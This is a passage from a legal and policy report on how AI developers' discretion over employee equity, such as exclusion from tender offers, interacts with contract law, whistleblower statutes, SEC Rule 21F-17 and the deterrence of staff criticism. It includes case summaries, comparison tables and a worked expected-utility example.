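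Both decisions concern people who left voluntarily. Seitz described the rule as applying "so long as the employee voluntarily terminated her employment". Someone the company dismissed after they raised a concern could argue that the rule does not apply to them because they did not choose to leave.

### When motive matters

A holder has a stronger case when the contract gives them a right and the company defeats it indirectly. In *Whitestone v. Pillarstone* (2024), an investor had an unrestricted right to redeem its partnership units. The general partner adopted a shareholder rights plan, or poison pill, that would have diluted the investor's stake if it redeemed, so the investor could redeem only at a loss. The pill let Pillarstone "buy time" and gain leverage in negotiations over separating the two businesses, according to McCarter & English's *Court of Chancery Confirms Implied Covenant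 as Viable Basis for Relief*. The court found a breach of the implied covenant, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Whitestone v. Pillarstone* (2024) reports, but staff seldom have a redemption right like this.

Hostile emails may not be enough to win either. In *Roth v. Sotera Health Company*, Will (2026) decided a claim by a senior executive who had resigned with millions of dollars in unvested equity. The equity would vest only if the company's private equity owners earned 2.5 times their investment while he worked there. In 2021 the owners planned to sell some of their shares, and proceeds of about $684 million would have met the target. The chief executive wrote that he would rather keep the sale below that figure "if possible". He had also written that he was "still in shock" at the size of the executive's holding, and was already planning to replace the executive. The sale brought the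 owners $588 million.

The executive lost after a three-day trial. Vice Chancellor Will found that market conditions and business decisions had determined the timing and structure of the company's share sales. The company had set a price and size that could have raised up to about $880 million, but demand was weak. The chief executive also had an ordinary reason to want a smaller sale, because managers whose equity had just vested might leave. An AI developer could give similar evidence about a tender offer. If investors wanted less stock than holders offered, an email complaining about a critic would not prove that the critic could otherwise have sold.

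### California law

Many AI company staff live in California, where the law protects them better. The state voids most noncompete agreements, and the Delaware Supreme Court listed it among the states whose courts review, rather than simply enforce, clauses that make former staff forfeit benefits if they compete.

California's Labor Code also restricts an employer's power to take back wages, so it matters whether equity counts as wages and when a worker has earned it. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay as restricted stock and lost it by resigning before it vested. The California Supreme Court held that he had not earned the stock because he had not stayed until the vesting date, as he had agreed to do. Someone with vested stock has met that condition and has a much stronger claim. The company might respond that the contract also required something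 else, such as signing a release, and that the holder had not fully earned the stock until then.

The type of equity matters too. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under the rule against taking wages back, because a right to buy shares is not money. Taking an engineer's shares for $0 would therefore be easier to challenge under that rule than cancelling their options. Profit units like OpenAI's don't fit neatly into either category. Excluding someone from a tender offer would be hardest to challenge as a taking of wages, since they keep their equity.

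Whether these rules protect a Californian depends on which state's law applies. In Rutledge's case, two agreements restricted him from competing for the same nine months. The courts applied Illinois law to one and refused to enforce it, then applied Delaware law to the other and upheld the forfeiture.

Section 925 of California's Labor Code lets people who mainly live and work in the state reject a contract term that would deprive them of the protection of California law, if the employer made the term a condition of employment. It applies to contracts made or changed since 2017, but not to workers whose own lawyer negotiated the term. In *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), the Court of Chancery relied on that exception to apply Delaware law to a California executive's noncompete. Most engineers sign standard contracts without a lawyer, so the exception would seldom apply to them. A company could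 argue instead that accepting equity was optional and therefore not a condition of employment. It could also argue that a dispute over removing an LLC member concerns the company's internal affairs, which courts normally decide under the law of the state where it was formed. The outcome is hard to predict, especially since many of these disputes go to private arbitration.

### Would an excluded critic win?

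The engineer in the earlier example held 1,000 vested units and published an article about OpenAI's safety testing. If the manager had then left the engineer out of the next tender offer under the 2023 agreement, a claim based on the contract alone would probably have failed. The agreement promised no one a place in a sale, and a judge who followed *Nemec* might well have dismissed the claim before the engineer saw any internal emails.

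The engineer's best argument, drawn from *Desert Equities*, would have been that although the manager had to choose participants somehow, nobody who joined OpenAI would have agreed to let it choose them according to what they said in public. The company would have replied that the agreement contains no such limit and that staff accepted the manager's control over sales. The engineer's case would have been much stronger if the tender papers had invited all former staff with two years of service, because the engineer could then have shown that the company broke its own rule.

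The engineer might also have relied on OpenAI's June 2024 announcement that former staff could take part equally. To enforce an announcement that was not part of the contract, a holder would usually have to show that they relied on it, for example by turning down another chance to sell.

| What the holder would have to prove | Where the evidence would be | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
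| The contract limits the choice of sellers, or leaves a gap | Full operating agreement or plan, with definitions; grant papers; tender terms | The manager had complete discretion |
| The holder would otherwise have qualified | Eligibility rules; list of people invited | A general rule excluded the holder, such as a ban on competitors' staff |
| The criticism caused the exclusion | Emails, board minutes and dated drafts of the invitation list | The decision came before the criticism, or had another cause |
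| The exclusion served no legitimate interest | Reasons recorded at the time; treatment of similar holders | It left more room for current staff to sell |
| The holder lost money | Offer price, any cutback and later sale prices | The units are now worth more |

The company has most of this evidence. A holder normally gets access to it only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss, as Walker's and Roth's did. In arbitration, the arbitrator decides how much the company must hand over.

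A holder could have difficulty proving a loss. Contract damages put the holder where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. If the price has risen by the time the holder can sell, as it did between OpenAI's last two sales, a court might award little or nothing.

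## Whether whistleblower and securities law reaches equity decisions

A company's motive often makes little difference to a contract claim, but it is central to a whistleblower claim. Even so, no general American whistleblower law clearly protects a former engineer whom a company excluded from a share sale for publishing an article about safety testing. To do so, a law would have to cover people who have already left, treat harm to their equity as retaliation, and protect the publication of the article.

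### How serious the harm must be

The broadest American test for retaliation comes from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a case under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer's action can count as retaliation if it could well discourage a reasonable employee from complaining about discrimination. The harm does not have to concern the job itself, because the Court reasoned that a ban covering only employment-related harm would leave employers other ways to retaliate.

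White's employer suspended her without pay for 37 days and later gave her full back pay. The Court still upheld the finding of retaliation, because a reasonable worker might well stay quiet to avoid a month without income. A shareholder could argue the same about a missed tender offer. They keep their shares and may eventually sell them for more, but OpenAI's last three sales were about ten months apart, and someone with most of their savings in the company might stay quiet rather than risk that wait.

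Former staff can use this test too, since the Court held in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) that Title VII protects them from retaliation. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” Defined*, a guide to jury instructions that the federal appeals court covering California updated in August 2026, still relies on *Burlington Northern*. But Title VII protects only complaints about discrimination, so it would not help someone who warned about an unsafe model. *Burlington Northern* matters here mainly because courts apply its test under other laws.

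### Laws for people who report fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. According to the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, it applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. SpaceX and Anthropic therefore came under the Act when they went public in 2026, as presumably did xAI as part of SpaceX.

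OpenAI is still private, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not cover its staff directly. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point to *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley protection to employees of a public company's contractors. An OpenAI employee might argue that OpenAI is a contractor to its listed customers. The comparison is weak because the employees in *Lawson* worked for private firms that ran public mutual funds, and those funds had no staff of their own.

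The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies, since the U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020) forbids any "employer" to retaliate. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports suspected fraud only to a manager would be protected at Anthropic, under Sarbanes-Oxley, but not at OpenAI.

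Both Acts bar discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment". Title VII's ban on retaliation does not contain those words, and in *Burlington Northern* the Supreme Court relied on their absence. A company could therefore argue that a tender offer is a deal between an owner and an investor, and has nothing to do with anyone's terms of employment. That argument is not very convincing for current staff, because companies hold these sales partly to retain them, but it is stronger for someone who left years ago.

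Courts have not settled the point. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court applied the *Burlington Northern* test to a Sarbanes-Oxley claim despite that Act's narrower wording. Labor Department regulations under the Act also count former employees as employees. But in *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), another appeals court read very similar words in the False Claims Act to exclude retaliation that began after the employee left. Potts had resigned from running a college campus and promised not to disparage her employer, which sued her when she complained to its accreditor. In 2021, a third appeals court held that the False Claims Act does cover retaliation after employment ends.

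To be protected, a report must be about fraud or a breach of securities law. A researcher who tells a regulator that a model is dangerous has not reported fraud, but reporting that the company told investors about safety tests it never ran would probably count.

The remedies suit a dismissed employee better than an equity holder excluded from a tender offer. Dodd-Frank provides reinstatement and double back pay, but a former employee loses no wages by missing the offer, so double back pay would give them nothing. Sarbanes-Oxley provides whatever relief will make the employee whole, which a court could more easily apply to a lost chance to sell equity.

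A criminal provision of Sarbanes-Oxley describes the harm much more broadly. It bars harming anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Cancelling a former employee's vested shares would easily fit that wording, and the maximum sentence is ten years. But a shareholder cannot bring a prosecution, and Gitau and colleagues point out that the law does not apply to most whistleblowing cases, including reports to Congress.

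### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to private companies and is not limited to fraud. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken any federal, state or local law and reports this to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. It does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, and this gap was the main complaint of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter.

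The section does not specify whether harm to equity counts. California courts generally ask whether the employer's action materially affected the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. A current employee whom the company excluded from a sale open to all their colleagues could make a good case that the exclusion did so. A former employee would again have to explain which term of employment the company could still affect.

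Motive is often harder to prove than harm. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

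California's SB 497 tries to make such cases easier to prove. Courts presume that punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. This helps much less with equity, because the decision may come after the 90 days. If a company holds a sale every ten months, someone who reports a concern on a random day has only about a 30 per cent chance that the next sale will fall within that period. A company could also schedule the sale for later.

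SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, protects some warnings even if the activity is lawful. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. But the report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

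SB 53 does not mention equity or former staff, but it forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A developer therefore could not lawfully make vested shares depend on a promise not to contact the attorney general.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan federal bill on 15 May 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. They would have to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, and they could go to court even if they had earlier signed an arbitration clause. The arbitration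 provision could matter a lot to equity holders, because SpaceX's equity plan and OpenAI's 2024 release both sent disputes to arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but found several weaknesses. One is that the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost anything it had done about the danger and argue that the employee was not protected.

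They also want the bill to mention equity. Like Dodd-Frank, it offers double back pay, and courts have not settled whether that includes unvested stock. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. Median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. If a court doubled only the salary half, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $557,000, which would replace their lost pay without penalising the company.

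Gitau and colleagues propose doubling all back pay "otherwise owed", including equity. This would help someone who lost unvested shares through dismissal, but probably not someone shut out of a tender offer, because the company never owed them a place in it. That person would have to prove their losses under the bill's separate provision for compensatory damages. The bill names former staff as protected, but it also keeps the phrase "terms and conditions of employment", so the argument about former staff could continue.

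The bill was still before a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) for 3 August listed only one enacted AI law, which concerned intimate images published without consent. In June, Representative Obernolte's office released a rival proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This discussion draft of a much wider bill includes a section against retaliation toward AI whistleblowers.

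### The European directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states implement through their own laws, would suit the engineer better. It protects people whose work relationship has ended, and it covers shareholders who report. It prohibits "any form of retaliation" and gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including financial loss and loss of income. The list does not mention equity, but an exclusion that cost the holder money could qualify. Once the holder shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the company must prove that it acted for a different and justified reason.

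Unlike the American laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. The EU's AI Act adds breaches of its own rules, but the directive still does not cover dangers that break no rule. An engineer employed in Dublin could plausibly use the directive against a developer, but one who worked in San Francisco and holds units in a Delaware company probably could not.

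| Law | Covers private AI developers | Covers former staff | Covers harm to equity | Protected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, under *Burlington Northern* | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it would deter a reasonable worker | Complaints about discrimination |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Mostly not | Yes under the regulations; disputed for later retaliation | Uncertain | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules, reported internally, to federal agencies or to Congress |
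| Dodd-Frank | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Breaches of securities law, reported to the SEC |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Uncertain | Probably for current staff | Any breach of law, reported internally or to government |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for the most advanced models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53, reported internally or to government |
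| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Not explicit | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers, reported internally, to government or to Congress |
| EU directive | Yes, where EU law applies | Yes | Probably, as financial loss | Breaches of listed EU laws, sometimes including public disclosure |

### Rule 21F-17 and the D. E. Shaw order

The SEC can act against a contract that deters reporting before anyone suffers retaliation. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, bars any person from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Such action includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects current and former employees, and the SEC does not have to show that the contract stopped anyone from reporting.

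The closest case to a threat against vested equity is the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023). D. E. Shaw is a New York investment firm that then managed about $109 billion. From 2011 to 2023, it made about 400 departing employees sign a release before they could receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. The release required them to declare that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency, so anyone who had already gone to the SEC would have had to lie or give up the money.

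Some departing employees' agreements also let the firm demand repayment of the deferred pay, plus its legal costs, if the employee did not sign the release or later revoked it. The release condition in OpenAI's 2023 agreement worked much the same way.

In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that no agreement stopped them from talking to regulators, and it updated its policies to match. But it didn't change its employment contracts until 2019 or the release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the confidentiality terms had at first discouraged from talking to the agency. The firm agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

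Even a clear announcement that staff may report does not excuse a company that keeps asking people to sign the old contract. The same standard is useful for judging promises about equity, which companies also tend to make in memos and handbooks without changing the documents that bind holders.

The fine was large for this kind of case but came to only about $25,000 for each release, and none of it went to the people who had signed. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* argues that the SEC should treat every silencing contract as a separate violation and fine the company either $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each one. For 400 releases, the total would be about $204 million or $446 million. At the lower figure, a company might well take more care over its exit papers.

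The rule also binds private companies. In September 2023 the SEC charged Monolith Resources, a private clean energy company in Nebraska, for making departing employees give up any reward for reporting fraud to the government, according to Constantine Cannon's *SEC Charges yet Another Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*.

An AI developer that threatened to keep someone out of a tender offer if they contacted the SEC would almost certainly break Rule 21F-17, because the rule covers "any action", not just contracts. The rule would be harder to apply to a developer that made no threat but quietly excluded the person afterwards. It does not apply if the person spoke only to a journalist.

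### The complaint against OpenAI

In July 2024 it became public that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes their main allegations about the company's agreements:

- The promises not to disparage OpenAI had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
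- The agreements were themselves confidential.
- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The last allegation closely resembles the Monolith case, and the second resembles the confidentiality terms at D. E. Shaw. The first is harder to assess because the general release that OpenAI used in 2024 preserved the right to file charges with government agencies. The complaint may have concerned other agreements, or the whistleblowers may have thought that a right to file charges was too narrow. None of the four allegations was about tender offers or repurchases, so even a complete victory for the whistleblowers might not have changed the company's powers over either.

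Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August and asked for answers within two weeks. He wanted copies of any agreements that OpenAI had changed, the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number, basis and outcome of any SEC investigations. If OpenAI had recorded any employee requests to disclose information, employees evidently believed they needed permission.

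A week later, the letter from Senator Warren's office raised the same problem as in the D. E. Shaw case. OpenAI had told other senators that its employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren's office asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment or exit agreement. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought that changing documents would not be enough. He asked what OpenAI was doing to become "an organization that welcomes oversight", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

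As of December 2026, no outcome of the complaint or reply to Grassley is publicly known. The SEC usually investigates in private, so it may never have opened a case, may have dropped the matter, or may still be investigating. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could act until 2029 over agreements that OpenAI used in early 2024. OpenAI has a better defence than D. E. Shaw had, because it released most former staff from their promises and told the senators that it had updated its documents. But D. E. Shaw still paid a penalty even though it, too, eventually corrected its documents.

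### Why a private company can choose who sells

The all-holders rule in US securities law would prevent a company from leaving a critic out of a tender offer, because it requires the buyer to open the offer to every owner of the class of shares. The SEC adopted the rule in 1986 in response to *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, a 1985 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court let an oil company exclude a hostile investor from an offer for its own shares.

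The SEC put the all-holders rule in regulations that do not cover private companies, so it does not protect their staff. When a company buys its own shares, the all-holders rule comes from Rule 13e-4. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Tender offers by issuers* limits Rule 13e-4 to certain investment funds and to companies that have registered a class of equity with the SEC or must file regular reports. A similar limit applies when an outside investor is the buyer. The all-holders rule did not cover OpenAI's sales to SoftBank and others, or its own purchase in August 2026.

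A private company can grow very large before this changes, because staff who received their shares as pay generally do not count toward the 2,000 holders of record that would force it to register. A developer could therefore have thousands of current and former employees with shares and still be free to choose which of them to invite to a tender offer. Once it goes public, the all-holders rule applies, but by then most holders can sell on the stock exchange without an invitation.

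Another set of rules, Regulation 14E, applies to tender offers by both public and private companies. Hanley's *Private Company Stock Buybacks and Tender Offers* lists the regulation's requirements for private companies, including a minimum offer period, extra time after a change in price or size, and prompt payment. These rules protect people who receive an offer but do not entitle anyone to receive one.

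The ban on fraud has the same limitation. A company that hides important facts from sellers can be liable to them, but an excluded holder has sold nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that someone who neither bought nor sold cannot sue for damages under the main federal rule against securities fraud.

A company can sometimes avoid even Regulation 14E by buying shares from a few people in separate deals. There is no exact line between such deals and a tender offer, so courts look at the eight factors of the *Wellman* test, including whether the buyer approached many owners, offered fixed terms, and pressured them to sell. Hanley writes that companies wanting to stay outside the rules usually limit the number of sellers and negotiate with each separately. A developer could let favoured former staff sell this way, and a critic might never hear of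 the sale.

The SEC has recently allowed quicker tender offers without changing who must receive one. Its April order halved the minimum period for some company-run offers to 10 business days (SEC, 2026). The order also cut the time a company must give holders to respond to changes, to 5 more business days if it changes the price or size of the offer and 2 for other important changes. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines*, this will probably lead more companies to run sales themselves instead of relying on outside investors.

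The shorter period gives an excluded holder only about two weeks to find out about the sale, hire a lawyer and persuade a judge to intervene before the money goes to other people. Gitau and colleagues propose letting courts protect whistleblowers while a case is still going on, but only after an official finds reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. An official could hardly do that in 10 business days unless the holder had complained before the sale began.

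### Warnings to the press and outside safety groups

Most of the criticism in the cases that prompted this debate was made publicly, and American whistleblower laws seldom protect public criticism. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its internal controls. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because newspapers are not among the recipients the Act lists. The American laws in the table would probably not protect an engineer who publishes an article or shares test results with an outside safety group either.

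Commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that there probably shouldn't be one, Nolan reported. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

There are good reasons for his view. A regulator can keep a secret and demand more documents to check an accusation, while a journalist or a small nonprofit may be able to do neither. The information itself may also be dangerous. According to Nolan, some of what OpenAI was investigating concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which could interest anyone hoping to steal a model. If the law protected every leak that an employee sincerely thought important, companies might tell their safety staff less.

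An employee may report a danger to a manager who ignores it, and then to an agency that has no power to act because the company has broken no law. Gitau and colleagues argue that the employee must then either stay silent or go public and lose all protection. They would protect public disclosure only if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the employee reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. They also suggest that governments could regulate AI developers more lightly if staff were free to raise the alarm.

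These conditions are close to the European ones and address much of the worry about careless leaks. The futility condition is the weakest, because an employee who distrusts both the company and the government could nearly always claim to believe that reporting was pointless. A court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, and the employee would not learn the court's decision until long after publishing.

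The argument about secrets also does not cover all criticism. An engineer can write that a company rushes its safety testing without revealing any technical detail, and in most cases the law still would not stop the company from excluding that engineer from the next share sale. If someone does reveal a secret, the company can sue for breach of confidence or theft of trade secrets, and it must prove its case before it collects anything. Congress could therefore leave leaks to the press unprotected and let companies dismiss people for them, but bar companies from cancelling or freezing equity those people had already earned.

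## Whether an unused power over equity deters criticism

A clause can deter criticism without ever being used. If it frightens every equity holder into silence, the company has nobody to punish, and its record looks the same as if nobody had taken the clause seriously. Companies often defend a harsh clause by saying they have never used it, as OpenAI did in 2024 about its power to cancel vested equity.

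Suppose 40 former employees each know something worrying about a developer that has a clause giving it power over their equity. If the clause doesn't frighten them, perhaps ten speak publicly and the company leaves their equity alone. If it does, perhaps one speaks, and the company leaves that person's equity alone too because it fears the publicity. Either way, the company can truthfully say that it has never cancelled anyone's equity. Outsiders who count the people who spoke still don't know how many others wanted to.

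OpenAI's tender offers show how an unused power over equity can deter criticism. Its exit papers threatened to exclude anyone who did not sign, but in June 2024 a spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had received chances to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". The word "eligible" leaves some doubt about whether people who had not signed could sell. If OpenAI did let them sell, it did not carry out its threat, but anyone who signed because of the threat had still promised not to criticise the company.

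Other evidence could separate a harmless clause from an effective one:

- **A change in the power.** If the clause was keeping people quiet, more of them should speak after the company gives it up.
- **Differences in exposure.** Among people who know the same things, those who have already sold most of their equity should be readier to speak.
- **What holders believed.** Emails, or questions to a lawyer, may show that someone thought about their equity before deciding whether to speak.
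- **What the company did with the clause.** It may have reminded people of the clause as they left, or refused to narrow it when asked. A company that never means to punish critics loses little by promising not to, though its lawyers may keep a broad power out of habit or in case of fraud.

There is a little evidence of what holders believed. In late May 2024, after OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested units, a former employee emailed the company that there were "further questions to address" before staff could feel safe from retaliation through their equity. The email asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and in what circumstances. At least one holder was therefore worried about the company's remaining powers but still gave the correspondence to CNBC.

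A stock market listing comes close to a natural test of whether this power deters criticism. Staff keep the same shares and still lose money if bad news lowers the price, but the company has much less say over who can sell. SpaceX's right to repurchase staff shares expired when it listed in June 2026. If its former staff became much more critical while they still held their shares, fear of the company's discretion would be a likely reason for their earlier silence. Another possible reason would be that they lacked the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which staff gain when a company lists. No comparison of staff criticism before and after a listing is publicly known.

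### What a 5 per cent risk is worth

Even a small chance of losing equity can matter a great deal to someone who owns little else. A holder with $6 million in vested equity and $0.5 million of other wealth might see a 5 per cent chance of losing all the equity by speaking out. The expected loss would be $300,000.

Most people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, because losing nearly everything hurts more than the average suggests. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that losing half of $1 million hurts as much as losing half of $10 million. With wealth in millions of dollars, the calculation runs as follows:

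1. If the holder stays silent, they keep $6.5 million, which has a utility of ln 6.5 = 1.872.
2. If they speak and lose the equity, they have $0.5 million, which has a utility of ln 0.5 = −0.693.
3. The expected utility of speaking is 0.95 × 1.872 + 0.05 × (−0.693) = 1.744.
4. A certain fortune of about $5.72 million has the same utility, because ln 5.72 = 1.744.
5. The holder would therefore give up $6.5 million − $5.72 million, or about $780,000, to avoid the risk.

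That is 2.6 times the expected loss. On these assumptions the holder will speak only if doing so is worth at least $780,000 to them, for example because they think it could prevent a serious accident.

The figure falls quickly as the holder sells equity and keeps the cash. The table excludes tax and assumes a constant 5 per cent chance of losing the remaining equity.

| Equity sold | Equity still at risk | Other wealth | Expected loss | What the holder would give up to avoid the risk |
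|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $0.5 million | $300,000 | $782,000 |
| $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $1.7 million | $240,000 | $422,000 |
| $3 million | $3 million | $3.5 million | $150,000 | $198,000 |
| $5 million | $1 million | $5.5 million | $50,000 | $54,000 |

Selling 20 per cent of the equity, a common limit in a single tender offer, cuts the last figure by 46 per cent, because the holder would have the proceeds to live on if the remaining equity were lost. The company therefore also influences how exposed its staff remain when it controls the timing and size of sales.

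A rising share price can undo the effect of a sale. If a holder sells $1.2 million of equity and the remaining $4.8 million then triples in value, they have $14.4 million at risk and would give up about $1.7 million to protect it. Staff at a fast-growing developer can sell equity several times and still have more to lose each year.

Suppose instead that the holder sees a 25 per cent chance of being excluded from a sale, and thinks exclusion would cost them a fifth of the equity's value, or $1.2 million. The expected loss is again $300,000, but the holder would give up only about $323,000 to avoid the risk, because they would still be rich if they were excluded. A small chance of ruin therefore deters more than a larger chance of a moderate loss, even when the expected loss is the same. A holder who urgently needs cash might see exclusion as much closer to ruin.

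These results depend on what counts as wealth. If the holder also expects future earnings worth $3 million today, the $782,000 falls to about $463,000. That reduction would matter little to someone who thinks speaking could also end their career, because those earnings would be at risk too.

They also depend heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which is only the holder's guess. At 1 per cent the holder would give up about $165,000, and at 10 per cent about $1.5 million. A company can change that guess without punishing anyone, for instance by mentioning the clause in an exit interview.

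Research on noncompete agreements provides some evidence that wealth weakens a legal threat. Maryland Smith's *How Noncompete Clauses Can Backfire* (2017) describes a study in which strict enforcement discouraged less experienced and lower-paid workers from starting rival businesses but did little to stop proven leaders with more resources. Those leaders may also have expected to earn more from their new businesses, so wealth may not be the whole explanation.

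### Owning shares and fearing the company

A holder has a reason to stay quiet even if the company has no power over them, because bad news can lower the value of their shares. If an article about poor safety testing cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the holder in the example would lose $60,000. An engineer at a listed company faces the same kind of loss but can usually sell before speaking out, subject to insider trading rules.

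Equity holders' ordinary interest in the share price is different from fear that the company will use its discretion to take or freeze their equity. Limiting the company's discretion would remove the fear, but holders would still want the price to rise.

Most research on equity and whistleblowing concerns employees' ordinary financial interest in their equity. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied stock options granted to ordinary staff at US companies accused of misreporting their finances. It compared these companies with others that were not accused, and with their own behaviour in other years. Posner (2016) gives the sample as 784 shareholder class actions, while Fortune (2017) describes it as 663 firms that faced litigation between 1996 and 2011.

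Companies accused of misreporting granted 14 per cent more options during the alleged misreporting, and their grants fell by 32 per cent after it stopped. Companies that avoided whistleblowing allegations had granted staff options on an average of 2.44 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.37 per cent at companies where an employee blew the whistle. Call and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with managers using options to discourage whistleblowing.

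Staff who hold options have an incentive to keep quiet about fraud, because an option is worth more while the fraud inflates the share price and may be worth nothing once it comes out. But a growing company may grant many options because it is hiring, and staff who believe in its future may be slower to suspect fraud. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, describes the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and recommends more research to rule out other explanations.

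Even if Call and colleagues are right about the cause, they measured the effect of owning options, not of a company's power over vested shares. That effect may include some fear of retaliation, since people who are dismissed usually lose their unvested options. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites related findings by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) on unrestricted stock, which staff can sell without the company's permission. It also gives the opposite argument, that long-term owners should want to stop a fraud before it grows. Either argument could apply to an AI safety problem, because fixing it early might save the company from a disaster but publicising it might stop a product launch.

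### What happens when retaliation costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested fear of retaliation more directly, using large increases in American unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, but they do not make a workplace more dangerous or give staff a larger stake in the share price. If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, complaints should rise when benefits do.

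Complaints to the workplace safety regulator rose. Many of the extra complaints probably had substance, because the regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated at companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where staff had more reason to expect retaliation.

This is better evidence than the options study that the threat of punishment silences people, because the researchers could see what happened when the cost of being dismissed changed. The result is less certain because benefits may have risen while other things about the job market were also changing. The study is about dismissal, not equity, and most of the workers it covered presumably had far less money at stake than an AI engineer. It still suggests that a company can silence some people without punishing them, because they expect punishment to be costly.

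Employees who speak out have good reason to expect retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the named employee whistleblowers, 82 per cent said their employer had fired them, pressed them to quit or significantly changed their job. These were the employees' own allegations, and the figure covers only people whose names became public. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) notes that large-sample evidence on what happens to whistleblowers was lacking.

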